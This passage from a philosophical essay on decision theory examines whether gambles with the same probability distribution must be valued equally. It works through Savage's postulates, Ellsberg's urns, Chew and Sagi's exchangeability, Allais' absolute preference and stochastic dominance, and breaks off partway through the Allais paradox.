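Indifference between gambles with the same distribution follows from much less than the whole theorem. Let *A* and *B* be disjoint events, and let (*x*, *y*; *h*) be the gamble that yields *x* on *A*, *y* on *B* and the outcomes of *h* everywhere else.

1. If *A* and *B* are equally probable, the agent is indifferent between staking a prize *x* on *A* and staking it on *B*, with *y* as the outcome otherwise. So (*x*, *y*; *y*) ~ (*y*, *x*; *y*), where ~ stands for indifference.
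2. These two gambles agree outside *A* and *B*, where both yield *y*. P2 lets us replace the shared *y* with anything, so (*x*, *y*; *h*) ~ (*y*, *x*; *h*) for every *h*.
3. By P4, the first step holds for every other pair of outcomes of which she prefers one, so the second does too. If she is indifferent between the two outcomes, P2 and P3 already make her indifferent to swapping them.

The agent can therefore swap any two outcomes between *A* and *B* without making the gamble better or worse, whatever it yields elsewhere.

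Suppose a fair die is rolled. Let *A* be a roll of 1 or 2, *B* a roll of 3 or 4, and *C* a roll of 5 or 6. The agent has told us only that she doesn't care which of these events wins her a prize of 100 euros.

| Gamble | *A* | *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Intermediate gamble | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| *g* | 0 | 90 | 30 |

By P4, she is also indifferent between a bet that pays 90 on *A* and 30 otherwise, (90, 30, 30), and one that pays 90 on *B* and 30 otherwise, (30, 90, 30). Both pay 30 on *C*, and P2 lets us change that to 0, so she is indifferent between *f*, (90, 30, 0), and the intermediate gamble, (30, 90, 0). She is likewise indifferent between (30, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 30). Both pay 0 on *B*, and changing that to 90 gives the intermediate gamble and *g*, (0, 90, 30), so she is indifferent between those too. By transitivity, she is indifferent between *f* and *g*.

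The two gambles pay different amounts whatever the roll. The first pays 90 more on *A*, and the second pays 60 more on *B* and 30 more on *C*. We used two swaps to show that these advantages offset each other, and we did not need to know what 30 or 90 euros are worth to her. The same method, which does not use P6, works for any order of the three amounts and for any finite number of equally probable events, because we can produce every rearrangement by swapping two outcomes at a time.

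We can often handle other probabilities easily by splitting events. Suppose one gamble pays 90 on a roll of 1, 2 or 3, 30 on a 4 or 5, and nothing on a 6. Another pays nothing on a 1, 30 on a 2 or 3, and 90 on a 4, 5 or 6. Each pays 90 with probability 1/2, 30 with probability 1/3 and nothing with probability 1/6. If we treat the six faces as separate events, we can turn the first gamble into the second by swapping the outcomes of 1 and 6, of 2 and 4, and of 3 and 5.

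This doesn't work when the probabilities have no common unit, for instance if one of them is 1/√2. For such cases Savage used P6, from which he had proved that every event has a part with any given fraction of its probability. Suppose *f* and *g* have the same distribution. We start with the outcome 90. Both gambles pay 90 with the same total probability, so the event on which only *f* pays 90 is as probable as the event on which only *g* does. On the second event, *f* may pay 30 in some states and nothing in others. By P6, we can cut the first event into pieces that match these parts in probability, then swap the outcomes of *f* between each piece and its matching part. Afterwards, *f* pays 90 exactly where *g* does, apart from events of probability zero. We leave the states that pay 90 alone and do the same for the next outcome. With finitely many outcomes, we eventually turn *f* into *g*.

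### Is the argument circular?

Savage defined "equally probable" by indifference between bets and then proved that gambles with equal probabilities are equally good. This proves nothing new about the mirror-image coin bets, because his theory defines heads and tails as equally probable for an agent when she is indifferent between those bets.

The result does go beyond the definition for other gambles, because Savage derives many indifferences between them from indifference about where to stake a single prize. The agent with the die told us where she would stake the 100 euros, and that alone doesn't settle how she compares two gambles with three different payments each. She could give that answer and still prefer *f* to *g*, but she would then violate P1, P2 or P4.

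Ramsey's definition of a belief of degree one half has a similar structure. He began with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth doesn't matter to the agent for its own sake. She believes it to degree one half if she prefers *x* to *y* but is indifferent between getting *x* if it is true and *y* if it is false, and the reverse. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, presents this as part of a proposal for measuring degrees of belief empirically, and offers a theorem that avoids ethically neutral propositions. Ramsey measured the strength of a belief by how far someone is ready to act on it. On this view, no deeper fact about her belief could explain the indifference, so anyone who charges circularity is asking for a justification that could not exist.

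A defender of Savage can also appeal to P4, which requires an agent to rank bets on two events the same way whatever the prize. If her indifference between the bets depended on the size of the prize, it would be odd to call it a judgement about the events. P2 makes the resulting ranking of events additive, as a ranking by probability is. Given both axioms, it is reasonable to infer from her bets how likely she considers the events. Ramsey also assumed that if an indifference of this kind holds for one pair of outcomes, it holds for every pair.

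This is a good reply to someone who finds the definition arbitrary, but it doesn't help with the agent from the previous section who counts payments on heads double. She prefers the heads bet at every stake, so she satisfies P4. If her world has enough other states, she can satisfy P6 as well. Doubling heads and adding tails gives the same ranking as weighting them by 2/3 and 1/3, so Savage's theorem assigns heads a probability of 2/3. She may object that she thinks the coin is fair and that money is twice as useful to her after heads. But Savage inferred probabilities from bets by assuming that an outcome is equally valuable in every state, so his theory can't represent her objection. Under the probabilities it assigns her, the heads bet and the tails bet have different distributions.

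Savage's postulates therefore do not require anyone to be indifferent between the mirror-image bets. He also didn't want a postulate that would make people regard the sides of a symmetrical coin as equally likely. Under the traditional principle of insufficient reason, possibilities are equally probable when no argument favours one over another. Savage saw some truth in this principle, but gave an example in which it conflicts with itself. Suppose we know only that an urn contains two white balls, two black balls, or one of each. If these three cases are equally probable, the chance of one of each is 1/3. But if the four possible colour combinations of the first and second ball are equally probable, the chance is 1/2. Savage noted that very different people agree about coins and dice, but he didn't think the cases in which they agree could be defined well enough for a postulate.

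### Ellsberg's urns

Indifference between bets may also fail to reveal a probability. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described being indifferent between a bet on heads and a bet on tails. An observer who inferred that he thought heads and tails equally likely would be "a little hasty", he wrote, because he might only be comparing the worst outcomes, which are the same for both bets. Someone who did this would also be indifferent between betting that a die will show an ace and betting that it won't.

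Ellsberg's first example involves two urns, each with 100 balls. Urn I contains red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. A bet on a colour pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from the specified urn is that colour. Most people whom Ellsberg asked were indifferent between red and black within each urn, but preferred to bet on Urn II rather than Urn I for either colour. A small minority preferred Urn I for both colours. Ellsberg collected these answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but he cited a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman as strong support. The pattern persisted when people first saw a sample of one red and one black ball from Urn I, though they became less reluctant to draw from it.

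To show that this violates Savage's postulates, Ellsberg marked each ball with the number of its urn and put all 200 into a single urn. He assumed that people would remain indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the same original urn, and also between betting on any ball marked I and any ball marked II, since there are 100 of each. The four payments in each bracket below are for red I, black I, red II and black II, in that order. Now suppose someone prefers betting on red II to betting on red I.

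| Step | Preferred gamble | Other gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Red II preferred to red I | (0, 0, 100, 0) | (100, 0, 0, 0) |
| P2: both also pay 100 on black II | (0, 0, 100, 100) | (100, 0, 0, 100) |
| Replace a bet on any II by a bet on any I | (100, 100, 0, 0) | (100, 0, 0, 100) |
| P2: neither pays on red I any more | (0, 100, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 100) |

In the last row, she prefers black I to black II. Since she is indifferent between red and black in each urn, she must also prefer red I to red II, which contradicts the first row. Ellsberg started from the opposite preference, but the steps are the same.

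Someone who dislikes unknown chances would probably object to the last step. The gamble (100, 100, 0, 0) has a known chance of 1/2, because the red and black balls marked I add up to 100. Removing the payment on red I makes that chance unknown, and it changes the other gamble's chance from unknown to a known 1/4. So P2 requires her to keep her preference even though the other gamble is now the one with the known chance.

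The second example tests P2 directly. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in an unknown ratio.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| On black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| On red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| On black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

People very often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose chance they know, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". But the second pair of bets differs from the first only in the shared payment on yellow, so P2 requires anyone who prefers red to black to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No probabilities fit these preferences either, because red would have to be more probable than black, and "red or yellow" less probable than "black or yellow".

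This also shows how the swapping derivation could fail. If we remove red balls until such a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, the two colours are equally probable for her by Savage's definition. But if yellow pays 100, she still much prefers to have the other 100 on black rather than on red, so she is not indifferent to swapping the outcomes of the two colours.

Ellsberg's bettors violate the rule about equivalent gambles if their indifference between the colours in Urn I shows that each has a probability of 1/2, since a bet on red then has the same distribution with either urn. But Ellsberg thought that their choices do not reveal probabilities for Urn I at all. In that case, bets on that urn have no definite distribution, and the rule doesn't apply to them. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, also describe such preferences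 as violating the hypothesis that subjective probabilities can represent people's uncertain beliefs. On this view, Ellsberg's examples undermine Savage's way of establishing that chances are equal more than they undermine the claim that equal chances have equal value.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who hold that a rational agent has a probability for every event, can treat these preferences as mistakes. Ellsberg reports that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought people might need "more drill" in following Savage's axioms. Raiffa's own intuitions tended to violate them, but he felt guilty about it and analysed the problem further. Others, including the economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, did not violate the axioms, or said that they wouldn't. But some thoughtful people stood by their choices after reconsidering them in light of the axioms. According to Ellsberg, Savage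 was one of these people when last tested.

A better Bayesian argument uses a coin. Ellsberg mentions in a footnote that people who may choose both the urn and the colour could toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on in Urn I. If the urn contains *r* red balls, their chance of winning is then

1/2 × *r*/100 + 1/2 × (100 − *r*)/100 = 1/2,

whatever *r* is. This is the same known chance that Urn II offers, so the unknown ratio is no longer a reason to avoid Urn I.

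Suppose you will bet on red if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails, and you can choose the urn. You would rather draw from Urn II if the coin landed heads, and also if it landed tails. By the sure-thing principle, you should then prefer Urn II before the toss as well. But before the toss, both urns offer a known chance of 1/2, so a dislike of unknown chances cannot explain this preference.

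Ellsberg's bettors can answer that they are indifferent between the urns before the toss but prefer Urn II after it, because the coin protects them against an unfavourable ratio only until they know which colour they have. This answer means giving up the sure-thing principle, so the coin argument will persuade only those who already find the principle more convincing than their preference for Urn II. The coin also doesn't help in Ellsberg's original questions, which let people choose a colour within a given urn or an urn for a given colour, but not both.

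Ellsberg thought people respond to "ambiguity", a quality of their information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and unanimity. They may consider red and black in Urn I equally likely on balance and still put little trust in that estimate. Savage had already written that we feel relatively "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others, and complained that neither his theory nor any other device he knew made this distinction less vague.

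### Interchangeable events within one source of uncertainty

The economists Chew Soo Hong and Jacob Sagi later started from the swaps instead of from bets. In *Event Exchangeability*, Chew and Sagi (2006) derive a unique probability without Savage's assumptions about monotonicity (P3), continuity (P6) or comparative likelihood (P4). In a draft of the article, Chew and Sagi (2005) call two non-overlapping events exchangeable if the agent is always indifferent to swapping their outcomes, whatever the gamble yields elsewhere. Savage needed P2 to get from indifference between two bets to this general indifference. Chew and Sagi include the general indifference in their definition of exchangeability, and P2 is not among their axioms.

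In addition to P1 and P5, the draft has three axioms:

- Of any two events that do not overlap, one has a part that is exchangeable with the other.
- If two events are exchangeable and we enlarge one of them by an event that is not null, the enlarged event is not exchangeable with the other or with any part of it.
- There is no infinite sequence of non-null events, none overlapping, in which each is exchangeable with the next.

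From these assumptions, Chew and Sagi prove, without assuming expected utility or P2, that the agent has a unique probability and is indifferent between any two gambles with the same distribution. But the starting point is stronger, since a critic who doubts that swapping is harmless will not grant that any two events are exchangeable.

The first axiom excludes Ellsberg's bettors. Chew and Sagi (2004) explain this in an earlier draft with an urn of 100 balls. Fifty are red, numbered 1 to 50, and the rest are blue or green in an unknown ratio. Suppose the agent would swap outcomes between green and blue, and between "green or blue" and red, which have 50 balls each. If all events are comparable, green might be exchangeable with some set of *n* red balls, where *n* is at most 25. Blue is then exchangeable with another *n* red balls, so "green or blue" is exchangeable with 2*n* red balls. Since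 it is also exchangeable with all 50, the second axiom requires 2*n* to be 50. The agent therefore values a bet on green exactly as much as a bet on 25 of the red balls.

People who think like Ellsberg's bettors would reject this. They would swap green with blue, and the first 25 red balls with the other 25, but they would not swap green with any set of red balls. Chew and Sagi's 2004 draft treats green and blue as belonging to one source of uncertainty and red to another. A source, or "small world", is a collection of events that is as large as possible while all its events remain comparable. Within each source the agent can have well-defined probabilities and be indifferent between gambles with the same distribution, but she need not be indifferent between two such gambles from different sources. Kopylov (2003), in *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains*, similarly derives probabilities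 only for a limited set of "risky" events, which the theorist can specify in advance or define through the agent's choices.

In Chew and Sagi's theory, red and black in Ellsberg's first example are interchangeable within each urn, but red from one urn is not interchangeable with red from the other. The heads bet and the tails bet depend on the same coin, so an agent can be indifferent between them whatever she thinks of the urns. But a bet on a coin and a bet on a die are equally good only if she treats the two devices as one source. Chew and Sagi identify the sources from her preferences, so their theory allows her to prefer Urn II but gives her no reason to do so.

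## Allais' position: absolute preference and the whole distribution

Allais took objective probabilities as given where they exist, rather than trying to derive probabilities from preferences. He asked how little else a rational agent has to accept. He defended this view against Savage and Samuelson at a conference on risk that the French national research centre (CNRS) hosted in Paris from 12 to 17 May 1952.

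Nearly all the American participants defended expected utility, as did the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. According to Mongin's *Le paradoxe d'Allais* (2014), the opposition consisted of three French engineer-economists: Allais, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat. Massé and Morlat worked for the state electricity company. Samuelson conceded that expected utility was "rather insignificant" as an explanation of what real people do, so the dispute was about whether a rational person should follow it, which Allais told the meeting was the only issue.

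Savage presented a draft of his axioms, which concern gambles whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, while Samuelson's axioms concerned gambles with given probabilities. Mongin finds that participants often overlooked this difference, and it created a problem for one of Allais' own axioms.

### The abstract definition of rationality

Allais (1953), in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, objected that a set of axioms cannot settle what rationality is, because we can ask whether the axioms themselves are rational. He therefore started from what he called an abstract definition. A rational man pursues ends that are consistent with each other and uses means that suit them. Allais drew three requirements from this:

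- The agent's choices form an ordering.
- The agent uses objective probabilities if they are available.
- The agent obeys the axiom of absolute preference, which requires choosing a gamble that dominates another.

Allais' point was that these requirements do not imply expected utility. He added an "experimental" definition of rationality, under which we learn what rationality allows from people whom everyone considers rational. The Allais paradox, discussed in the next section, belongs to this second part of his argument.

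Indifference between equivalent gambles is not one of the three requirements. An ordering alone doesn't imply it, since the woman who counts payments on heads double can rank every gamble on the coin. So it has to come from absolute preference, the use of objective probabilities, or both.

### Two readings of absolute preference

Allais took the axiom from Massé and Morlat, who had stated it at the conference. Mongin writes that, in substance, it requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first stochastically dominates the second. But he finds that both wordings can also suggest a dominance that presupposes states, which he blames on the period's confusion between the two frameworks.

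The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who reviewed an expanded version of Allais' article in 1959, identified the axiom with "the principle of admissibility". Statisticians use this name for the rule against choosing an option that another option dominates state by state. So Suppes seems to have understood the axiom in the statewise sense.

Two bets on a fair coin show why this matters.

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
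|---|---|---|
| First bet | 4 | 2 |
| Second bet | 1 | 3 |
| Second bet with its payments exchanged | 3 | 1 |

The first bet stochastically dominates the second, although it does not dominate it state by state, because it pays less on tails. The first bet is certain to pay at least 2 euros, while the second has only an even chance of doing so. Both have an even chance of paying at least 3, and only the first can pay 4. If we swap the second bet's payments, as in the last row, the first bet pays one euro more whichever way the coin lands.

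On the statewise reading, an agent may prefer the second bet. Suppose she counts a euro on tails four times as much as a euro on heads. The first bet is then worth 4 + 4 × 2 = 12 to her, and the second is worth 1 + 4 × 3 = 13. She never prefers less money in any state, so she satisfies the axiom. The statewise reading also does not constrain her preference between the heads bet and the tails bet, since each pays more than the other in one state. If this is what Allais meant, absolute preference gives no ground for indifference between equivalent gambles.

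### Weak and strict stochastic dominance

The stochastic reading does better, but only if it doesn't demand strict preference. Mongin defines stochastic dominance in the weak sense, without requiring a higher chance of reaching at least one payoff level, so the heads bet and the tails bet dominate each other. An agent required to *prefer* any dominating gamble would have to prefer each bet to the other, which is impossible.

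We can repair this in two ways. One is to require only that a dominating gamble be at least as preferred as the one it dominates. Indifference follows immediately, but as we have already seen, the principle then includes the indifference it is supposed to support.

The other way is to keep the requirement to prefer and strengthen the definition, so that a dominating gamble must give a higher chance for at least one outcome. This is closer to how philosophers now use the principle. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe it as a rational obligation to prefer one gamble to another. Neither coin bet dominates the other in this strict sense, so the principle doesn't directly determine how the agent should rank them.

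Absolute preference implies indifference between the two bets indirectly, if we add an assumption of continuity. Suppose the agent prefers the tails bet to the heads bet, and add a small amount *ε* to both payments of the heads bet. The improved bet pays 100 + *ε* on heads and *ε* on tails, so it strictly stochastically dominates the tails bet, and she must prefer it, however small *ε* is. But if her preferences are continuous, a preference for the tails bet should survive a sufficiently small improvement to the heads bet. So she cannot prefer the tails bet. By the same argument she cannot prefer the heads bet, and because her choices form an ordering, she must be indifferent.

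The argument works for any two gambles that pay money and have the same distribution. For other kinds of outcomes, Savage's P6 can often replace the small sums. If the agent prefers the tails bet, P6 lets us divide the states into finitely many events such that she would still prefer it if the heads bet also paid 100 on any one of them. At least one of these events overlaps tails with positive probability. Paying 100 on that event as well raises the heads bet's chance of winning above 1/2, so she must prefer the improved heads bet to the tails bet, which contradicts what P6 implied.

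The argument fails without continuity, which is not among Allais' three requirements. An agent could rank gambles on the coin by average winnings and break ties in favour of the one that pays more on heads. Her ordering is complete and transitive, and she uses the objective probabilities to work out the averages. She obeys strict stochastic dominance, because a dominating gamble always has higher average winnings. But she prefers the heads bet to the tails bet.

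I don't think this agent is a serious problem for Allais. She switches to tails as soon as the tails bet pays any more, as we would expect an indifferent person to do. The woman who counts heads double, by contrast, would choose 100 euros on heads over 199 euros on tails. Strict stochastic dominance rules out that choice even without continuity, and so ensures that a preference between equivalent money gambles isn't worth any positive sum.

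### Does stochastic dominance justify the indifference or assume it?

The argument for preferring the raised tails bet to the heads bet ran in the opposite direction. It assumed statewise dominance, transitivity and indifference between equivalent gambles, which together also imply strict stochastic dominance in general.

Suppose there are *n* equally probable states and a gamble *f* strictly stochastically dominates a gamble *g*. If we list each gamble's payments from highest to lowest, every payment of *f* must be at least as high as the payment of *g* in the same position. Suppose, for example, that the third payment of *g* were 50 and the third payment of *f* were lower. Then *g* would pay at least 50 in three or more states and *f* in at most two, so *f* would have a lower chance than *g* of paying at least 50, which contradicts the assumption that *f* dominates *g*.

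Now rearrange *g* so that its highest payment falls in the state where *f* pays most, its second-highest where *f* pays second most, and so on. Call the result *g*\*. It has the same distribution as *g*. In every state *f* pays at least as much as *g*\*, and in some state it pays more, since otherwise *f* and *g* would have the same distribution. The three assumptions then give:

1. The agent prefers *f* to *g*\*, by statewise dominance.
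2. She is indifferent between *g*\* and *g*, because they have the same distribution.
3. She prefers *f* to *g*, by transitivity.

The two bets from the table are the simplest case. The first is *f*, the second is *g*, and the last row is *g*\*.

So if an agent's preferences over money gambles are ordered and continuous and respect statewise dominance, the agent obeys strict stochastic dominance if and only if they are indifferent between equivalent gambles. Anyone who doubts this indifference has the same reason to doubt stochastic dominance where it goes beyond statewise dominance.

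This wouldn't be a problem if stochastic dominance were more obvious than the indifference. It does have some independent appeal. Whatever sum an agent hopes to reach, the first bet in the table gives her at least as good a chance of reaching it, so it seems perverse to take the second. But someone who cares how the coin lands will reply that this counts only the chances of reaching a sum and ignores the states in which she reaches it, and she rejected the indifference because those states matter. I think the argument from stochastic dominance therefore assumes most of what it was supposed to show. It still shows that an agent who refuses to be indifferent between equivalent gambles must sometimes accept a lower prize for the same chance of winning, or have preferences that the smallest improvement can reverse.

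*Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) identifies the assumption at issue as the "reduction principle", which says that preferences between acts should depend only on their probability distributions over outcomes. (This is different from the reduction of compound gambles, which concerns gambles whose prizes are gambles.) The paper suggests that the dispute between Allais and Savage over independence can be refocused on this principle and on transitivity, both of which also appear in the derivation above. Regret theory, discussed in a later section, gives up both because it compares what two gambles pay in the same state.

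### What it means to use objective probabilities

Perhaps the reduction principle belongs under Allais' second requirement, that a rational agent uses objective probabilities. This depends on what "using" them means. If the agent only has to believe that heads and tails are equally likely, the woman who counts heads double can meet the requirement. If the agent may consider only the probabilities of outcomes, the requirement is the reduction principle itself, and we have again assumed the indifference.

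Allais' reason for the requirement, as Mongin reports it, was that using objective probabilities is a condition for success in action. By objective probabilities he meant frequencies, which suggests an argument about the long run. Someone who makes the heads bet a thousand times will win about 500 times, and so will someone who makes the tails bet as often. Each will win around 50,000 euros in total, so neither seems to have a reason to prefer one policy to the other.

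But Allais could not rely much on this argument. A thousand sure payments of 50 euros also come to 50,000. If totals over many repetitions were the reason to be indifferent between the heads bet and the tails bet, they would also be a reason to be nearly indifferent between either bet and a sure 50 euros. Allais insisted that a prudent person may treat a bet and a sure payment very differently when she faces the choice once. He needed to explain why frequencies matter in a single choice without implying that only average winnings matter, and the remark about success doesn't do this.

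### Why dispersion matters

Allais thought that an outcome has a psychological value for a person that we can measure apart from any gamble. In 1952 he sent out a questionnaire asking, for example, whether people preferred inheriting 10 million to nothing more strongly than they preferred 150 million to 10 million. The answers would show how quickly additional money loses value. Allais held that expected utility made sense only if its utilities were these psychological values.

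Allais then argued that the average of the psychological values is not enough to rank gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of a psychological value of 0 or 100, and another gives 50 for certain. The averages are equal, but a prudent person may prefer the second and someone who enjoys risk may prefer the first. The diminishing value of money cannot explain this, because the psychological values already reflect it. Allais thought the American school's basic mistake was to neglect the dispersion of psychological values.

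Savage would not have accepted this description of his theory. He derives utilities from choices between gambles, so someone who prefers the sure outcome can have a utility for it above the halfway point. To disagree with Savage as well, Allais needed an agent whose caution no assignment of utilities could capture. His remarks about "complementarity" suggest such an agent, because he thought we should not value each chance in a gamble in isolation when the value of one can depend on the others.

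Absolute preference rules out some ways of penalising dispersion. Suppose someone values a gamble at its average payoff minus its standard deviation, a common measure of spread. A ticket with a 1/10 chance of 100 and otherwise nothing has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so she values it at −20 and would refuse it even for free. Absolute preference, on either reading, excludes this valuation, because the ticket cannot leave her worse off and may win her 100.

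A rule that works is to value a gamble at the average lower result of two independent plays. For an even chance of 0 or 100, the lower result is 100 only if both plays yield 100, which has probability 1/4. The value is therefore 25, well below the sure 50. The rule respects stochastic dominance because raising the chance of reaching a level also raises the chance that both plays reach it. It gives the heads bet and the tails bet the same value because the calculation depends only on the distribution.

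An agent who follows this rule violates P2, as an example with two tosses of a fair coin shows. The payments in the example are measured in psychological value.

| Gamble | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | First toss tails | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 20 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| *g* | 100 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |
| *f′* | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| *g′* | 100 | 0 | 20 | 16.25 |

For *g*, both plays yield 100 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so its value is 100 × 1/16 = 6.25. For *g′*, both plays yield at least 20 with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and both yield 100 with probability 1/16. The lower result is therefore exactly 20 with probability 8/16, and the value is 100 × 1/16 + 20 × 8/16 = 16.25. The agent prefers *g* to *f* but *f′* to *g′*, although the second pair differs from the first only in what both gambles pay if the first toss lands tails. She gives extra weight to the certainty of getting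 20 with *f′*. Expected utility cannot reproduce these preferences, whatever utilities are assigned to the outcomes.

The rule also illustrates a point about how to transform probabilities. Wakker, in *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, argues that the most natural method turns out to be questionable, and recommends "anticipated utility", which John Quiggin proposed in 1982. The natural method changes the probability of each outcome separately. Suppose we square each one. An even chance of 100 or 101 is then worth

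(1/2)² × 100 + (1/2)² × 101 = 50.25,

which is less than a sure 100, although the gamble can't pay less than 100. Anticipated utility instead transforms the chance of getting *at least* a given outcome. The agent is sure of 100 and has a 1/2 chance of one more, so the gamble is worth 100 + (1/2)² × 1 = 100.25. This is the value we get from the lower of two plays.

Absolute preference is therefore much weaker than the independence axiom, even when we read it as stochastic dominance. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) points out that independence implies strict stochastic dominance, but the agent who looks at the lower of two plays satisfies strict stochastic dominance while violating independence. Mongin credits Allais and his French colleagues with seeing this immediately. He complains that in their 1952 article Friedman and Savage tried to derive independence from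 stochastic dominance, and so confused a premise with its consequence.

But valuing the whole distribution doesn't give an agent a reason to ignore everything else. Allais allowed what happens on tails to affect how much a payment on heads is worth, but he still had to assume that it makes no difference *which* payment falls on heads. Savage could support this assumption with P2 once the agent had told him where she would stake a single prize. Allais rejected P2, so he needed another way to support the assumption.

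### Suppes' objection

Suppes agreed with Allais that axioms like Savage's do not define rationality. He compared them to rules of inference in logic, which we justify by showing that they yield only valid conclusions. We need a separate account of validity to do this, and Suppes knew of no serious attempt to give a similar account of rationality. But he thought Allais' abstract definition was far too vague to serve as one. Nobody could derive the three requirements from "consistent ends and suitable means" by ordinary logical argument.

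Suppes added that if we treat the three requirements as axioms instead, the resulting theory is a retreat from the American one. It rules out fewer choices, whereas he wanted a theory that rules out more. He thought Allais' counterexamples appealed to particular psychological traits, such as great prudence, or to very special circumstances, and that neither was relevant to a general theory of rationality.

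The charge of vagueness is fair, though it also applies to absolute preference, as the two readings of the axiom show. The complaint about weakness is less convincing. Allais wanted to show that a rational agent may depart from expected utility, so a stronger axiom is better for his purpose only if rationality requires it. Mongin compares a preference for certainty to the shape of a utility function, which economists treat as neither rational nor irrational. This seems right to me, and if prudence is not part of the general theory of rationality, the theory shouldn't forbid it either.

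Allais' theory is also stronger than Savage's in one respect that Suppes should have welcomed. Suppes complained that some agents satisfy all of Savage's axioms but are intuitively irrational, because the axioms hardly restrict how an agent turns her information into probabilities. One such agent gives heads a probability of 2/3 after learning that the coin is fair. Allais' second requirement excludes her. With the stochastic reading of absolute preference, his theory also excludes the woman who believes that the coin is fair but counts heads double. These are the two ways in which an agent can satisfy Savage's postulates and still prefer the heads bet. But Allais excluded both by assumption and gave little argument for the assumption.

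### Probabilities without P2

In 1992, the economists Mark Machina and David Schmeidler showed that an agent can have probabilities in Savage's sense, and value gambles with the same distribution equally, without satisfying P2. They dropped P2, strengthened P4, and kept Savage's ordering (P1), his condition on single outcomes (P3), the assumption that the agent is not indifferent among everything (P5), and continuity (P6).

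Recall that (*x*, *y*; *h*) yields *x* on *A*, *y* on *B* and the outcomes of *h* elsewhere, where *A* and *B* do not overlap. Suppose the agent prefers *x* to *y* and *x′* to *y′*. Machina and Schmeidler's condition is that, for all *h* and *h′*,

(*x*, *y*; *h*) ≽ (*y*, *x*; *h*) if and only if (*x′*, *y′*; *h′*) ≽ (*y′*, *x′*; *h′*).

If she would rather have the better of two outcomes on *A* than on *B*, this preference doesn't depend on which two outcomes they are or on what she gets elsewhere. Savage's P4 requires only that the preference not depend on which two prizes are used, when she gets the worse prize everywhere else. The condition above is stronger because it adds the part of P2 that we need for swaps.

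The condition directly implies that if she is indifferent about whether *A* or *B* wins her 100 euros, she is indifferent to swapping any two outcomes between them, whatever the gamble yields elsewhere. It also makes her ranking of events additive. If *C* overlaps neither *A* nor *B*, replacing bets on *A* and *B* with bets on "*A* or *C*" and "*B* or *C*" only adds the same prize on *C* to both, so it cannot change her preference between them. We can then construct numerical probabilities much as Savage did, and use swaps to turn any gamble with finitely many outcomes into any other with the same distribution. The agent also obeys strict stochastic dominance, but she need not maximise expected utility.

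Someone like Allais, who rejects P2 because he values security, can accept this condition. In the die example, where *A*, *B* and *C* each cover two of the six faces, (90, 30, 0) and (30, 90, 0) could both leave the agent with nothing. If we change the shared payment on *C* to 500, both guarantee her at least 30. Neither gamble gains an advantage in security, because the two have the same payments in a different order. In the violation of P2 above, by contrast, changing the shared payment from 0 to 20 removed all the risk from *f* but not from *g*. The agent who looks at the lower of two plays satisfies Machina and Schmeidler's condition. If *A* is more probable than *B*, placing the better outcome on *A* gives a stochastically dominating gamble whatever the payments on other events, and if they are equally probable, swapping the two outcomes leaves the distribution unchanged.

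Ellsberg's bettors do violate the condition, because the shared payment on yellow reverses their preference between red and black. So it does not suit people who object to P2 because they dislike unknown chances. Allais asked for objective probabilities only where they are available, and they aren't available for black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn.

The woman who counts heads double also satisfies the condition. She always wants the better payment on heads, and Machina and Schmeidler's theorem, like Savage's, would give heads a probability of 2/3. Allais could exclude her by requiring agents to be indifferent between winning a prize on heads and winning it on tails when the coin is fair. Machina and Schmeidler's condition would then extend this indifference to every other gamble in which equally probable events exchange their outcomes. But the theorem gives no reason to be indifferent between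 the heads bet and the tails bet in the first place.

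## Whether an outcome shared by two gambles may be ignored

Savage and Allais would both have been indifferent between the heads bet and the tails bet. They disagreed about P2, which lets us change the outcomes that two gambles share without changing how we rank the gambles. Allais devised a pair of choices in which many careful people violate P2, and Savage was one of the first to violate it.

### Allais' two choices

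During a lunch break at the 1952 conference, Allais asked Savage to choose between Gambles 1 and 2 below, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. The amounts are those Allais published in 1953, in millions of French francs.

| Gamble | Prizes and probabilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 for certain |
| 2 | 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01 |
| 3 | 100 with probability 0.11, nothing with probability 0.89 |
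| 4 | 500 with probability 0.10, nothing with probability 0.90 |

Allais thought that a very prudent person would choose Gambles 1 and 4. Gamble 1 makes her rich for certain, and she won't risk that for a chance of more. With either Gamble 3 or Gamble 4 she will probably win nothing, so she chooses the one with the bigger prize.

No utility function fits this pattern. If she maximises expected utility and prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

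*u*(100) > 0.10 · *u*(500) + 0.89 · *u*(100) + 0.01 · *u*(0).

Subtracting 0.89 · *u*(100) from both sides gives

0.11 · *u*(100) > 0.10 · *u*(500) + 0.01 · *u*(0).

If she also prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.10 · *u*(500) + 0.90 · *u*(0) > 0.11 · *u*(100) + 0.89 · *u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89 · *u*(0) gives

0.10 · *u*(500) + 0.01 · *u*(0) > 0.11 · *u*(100).

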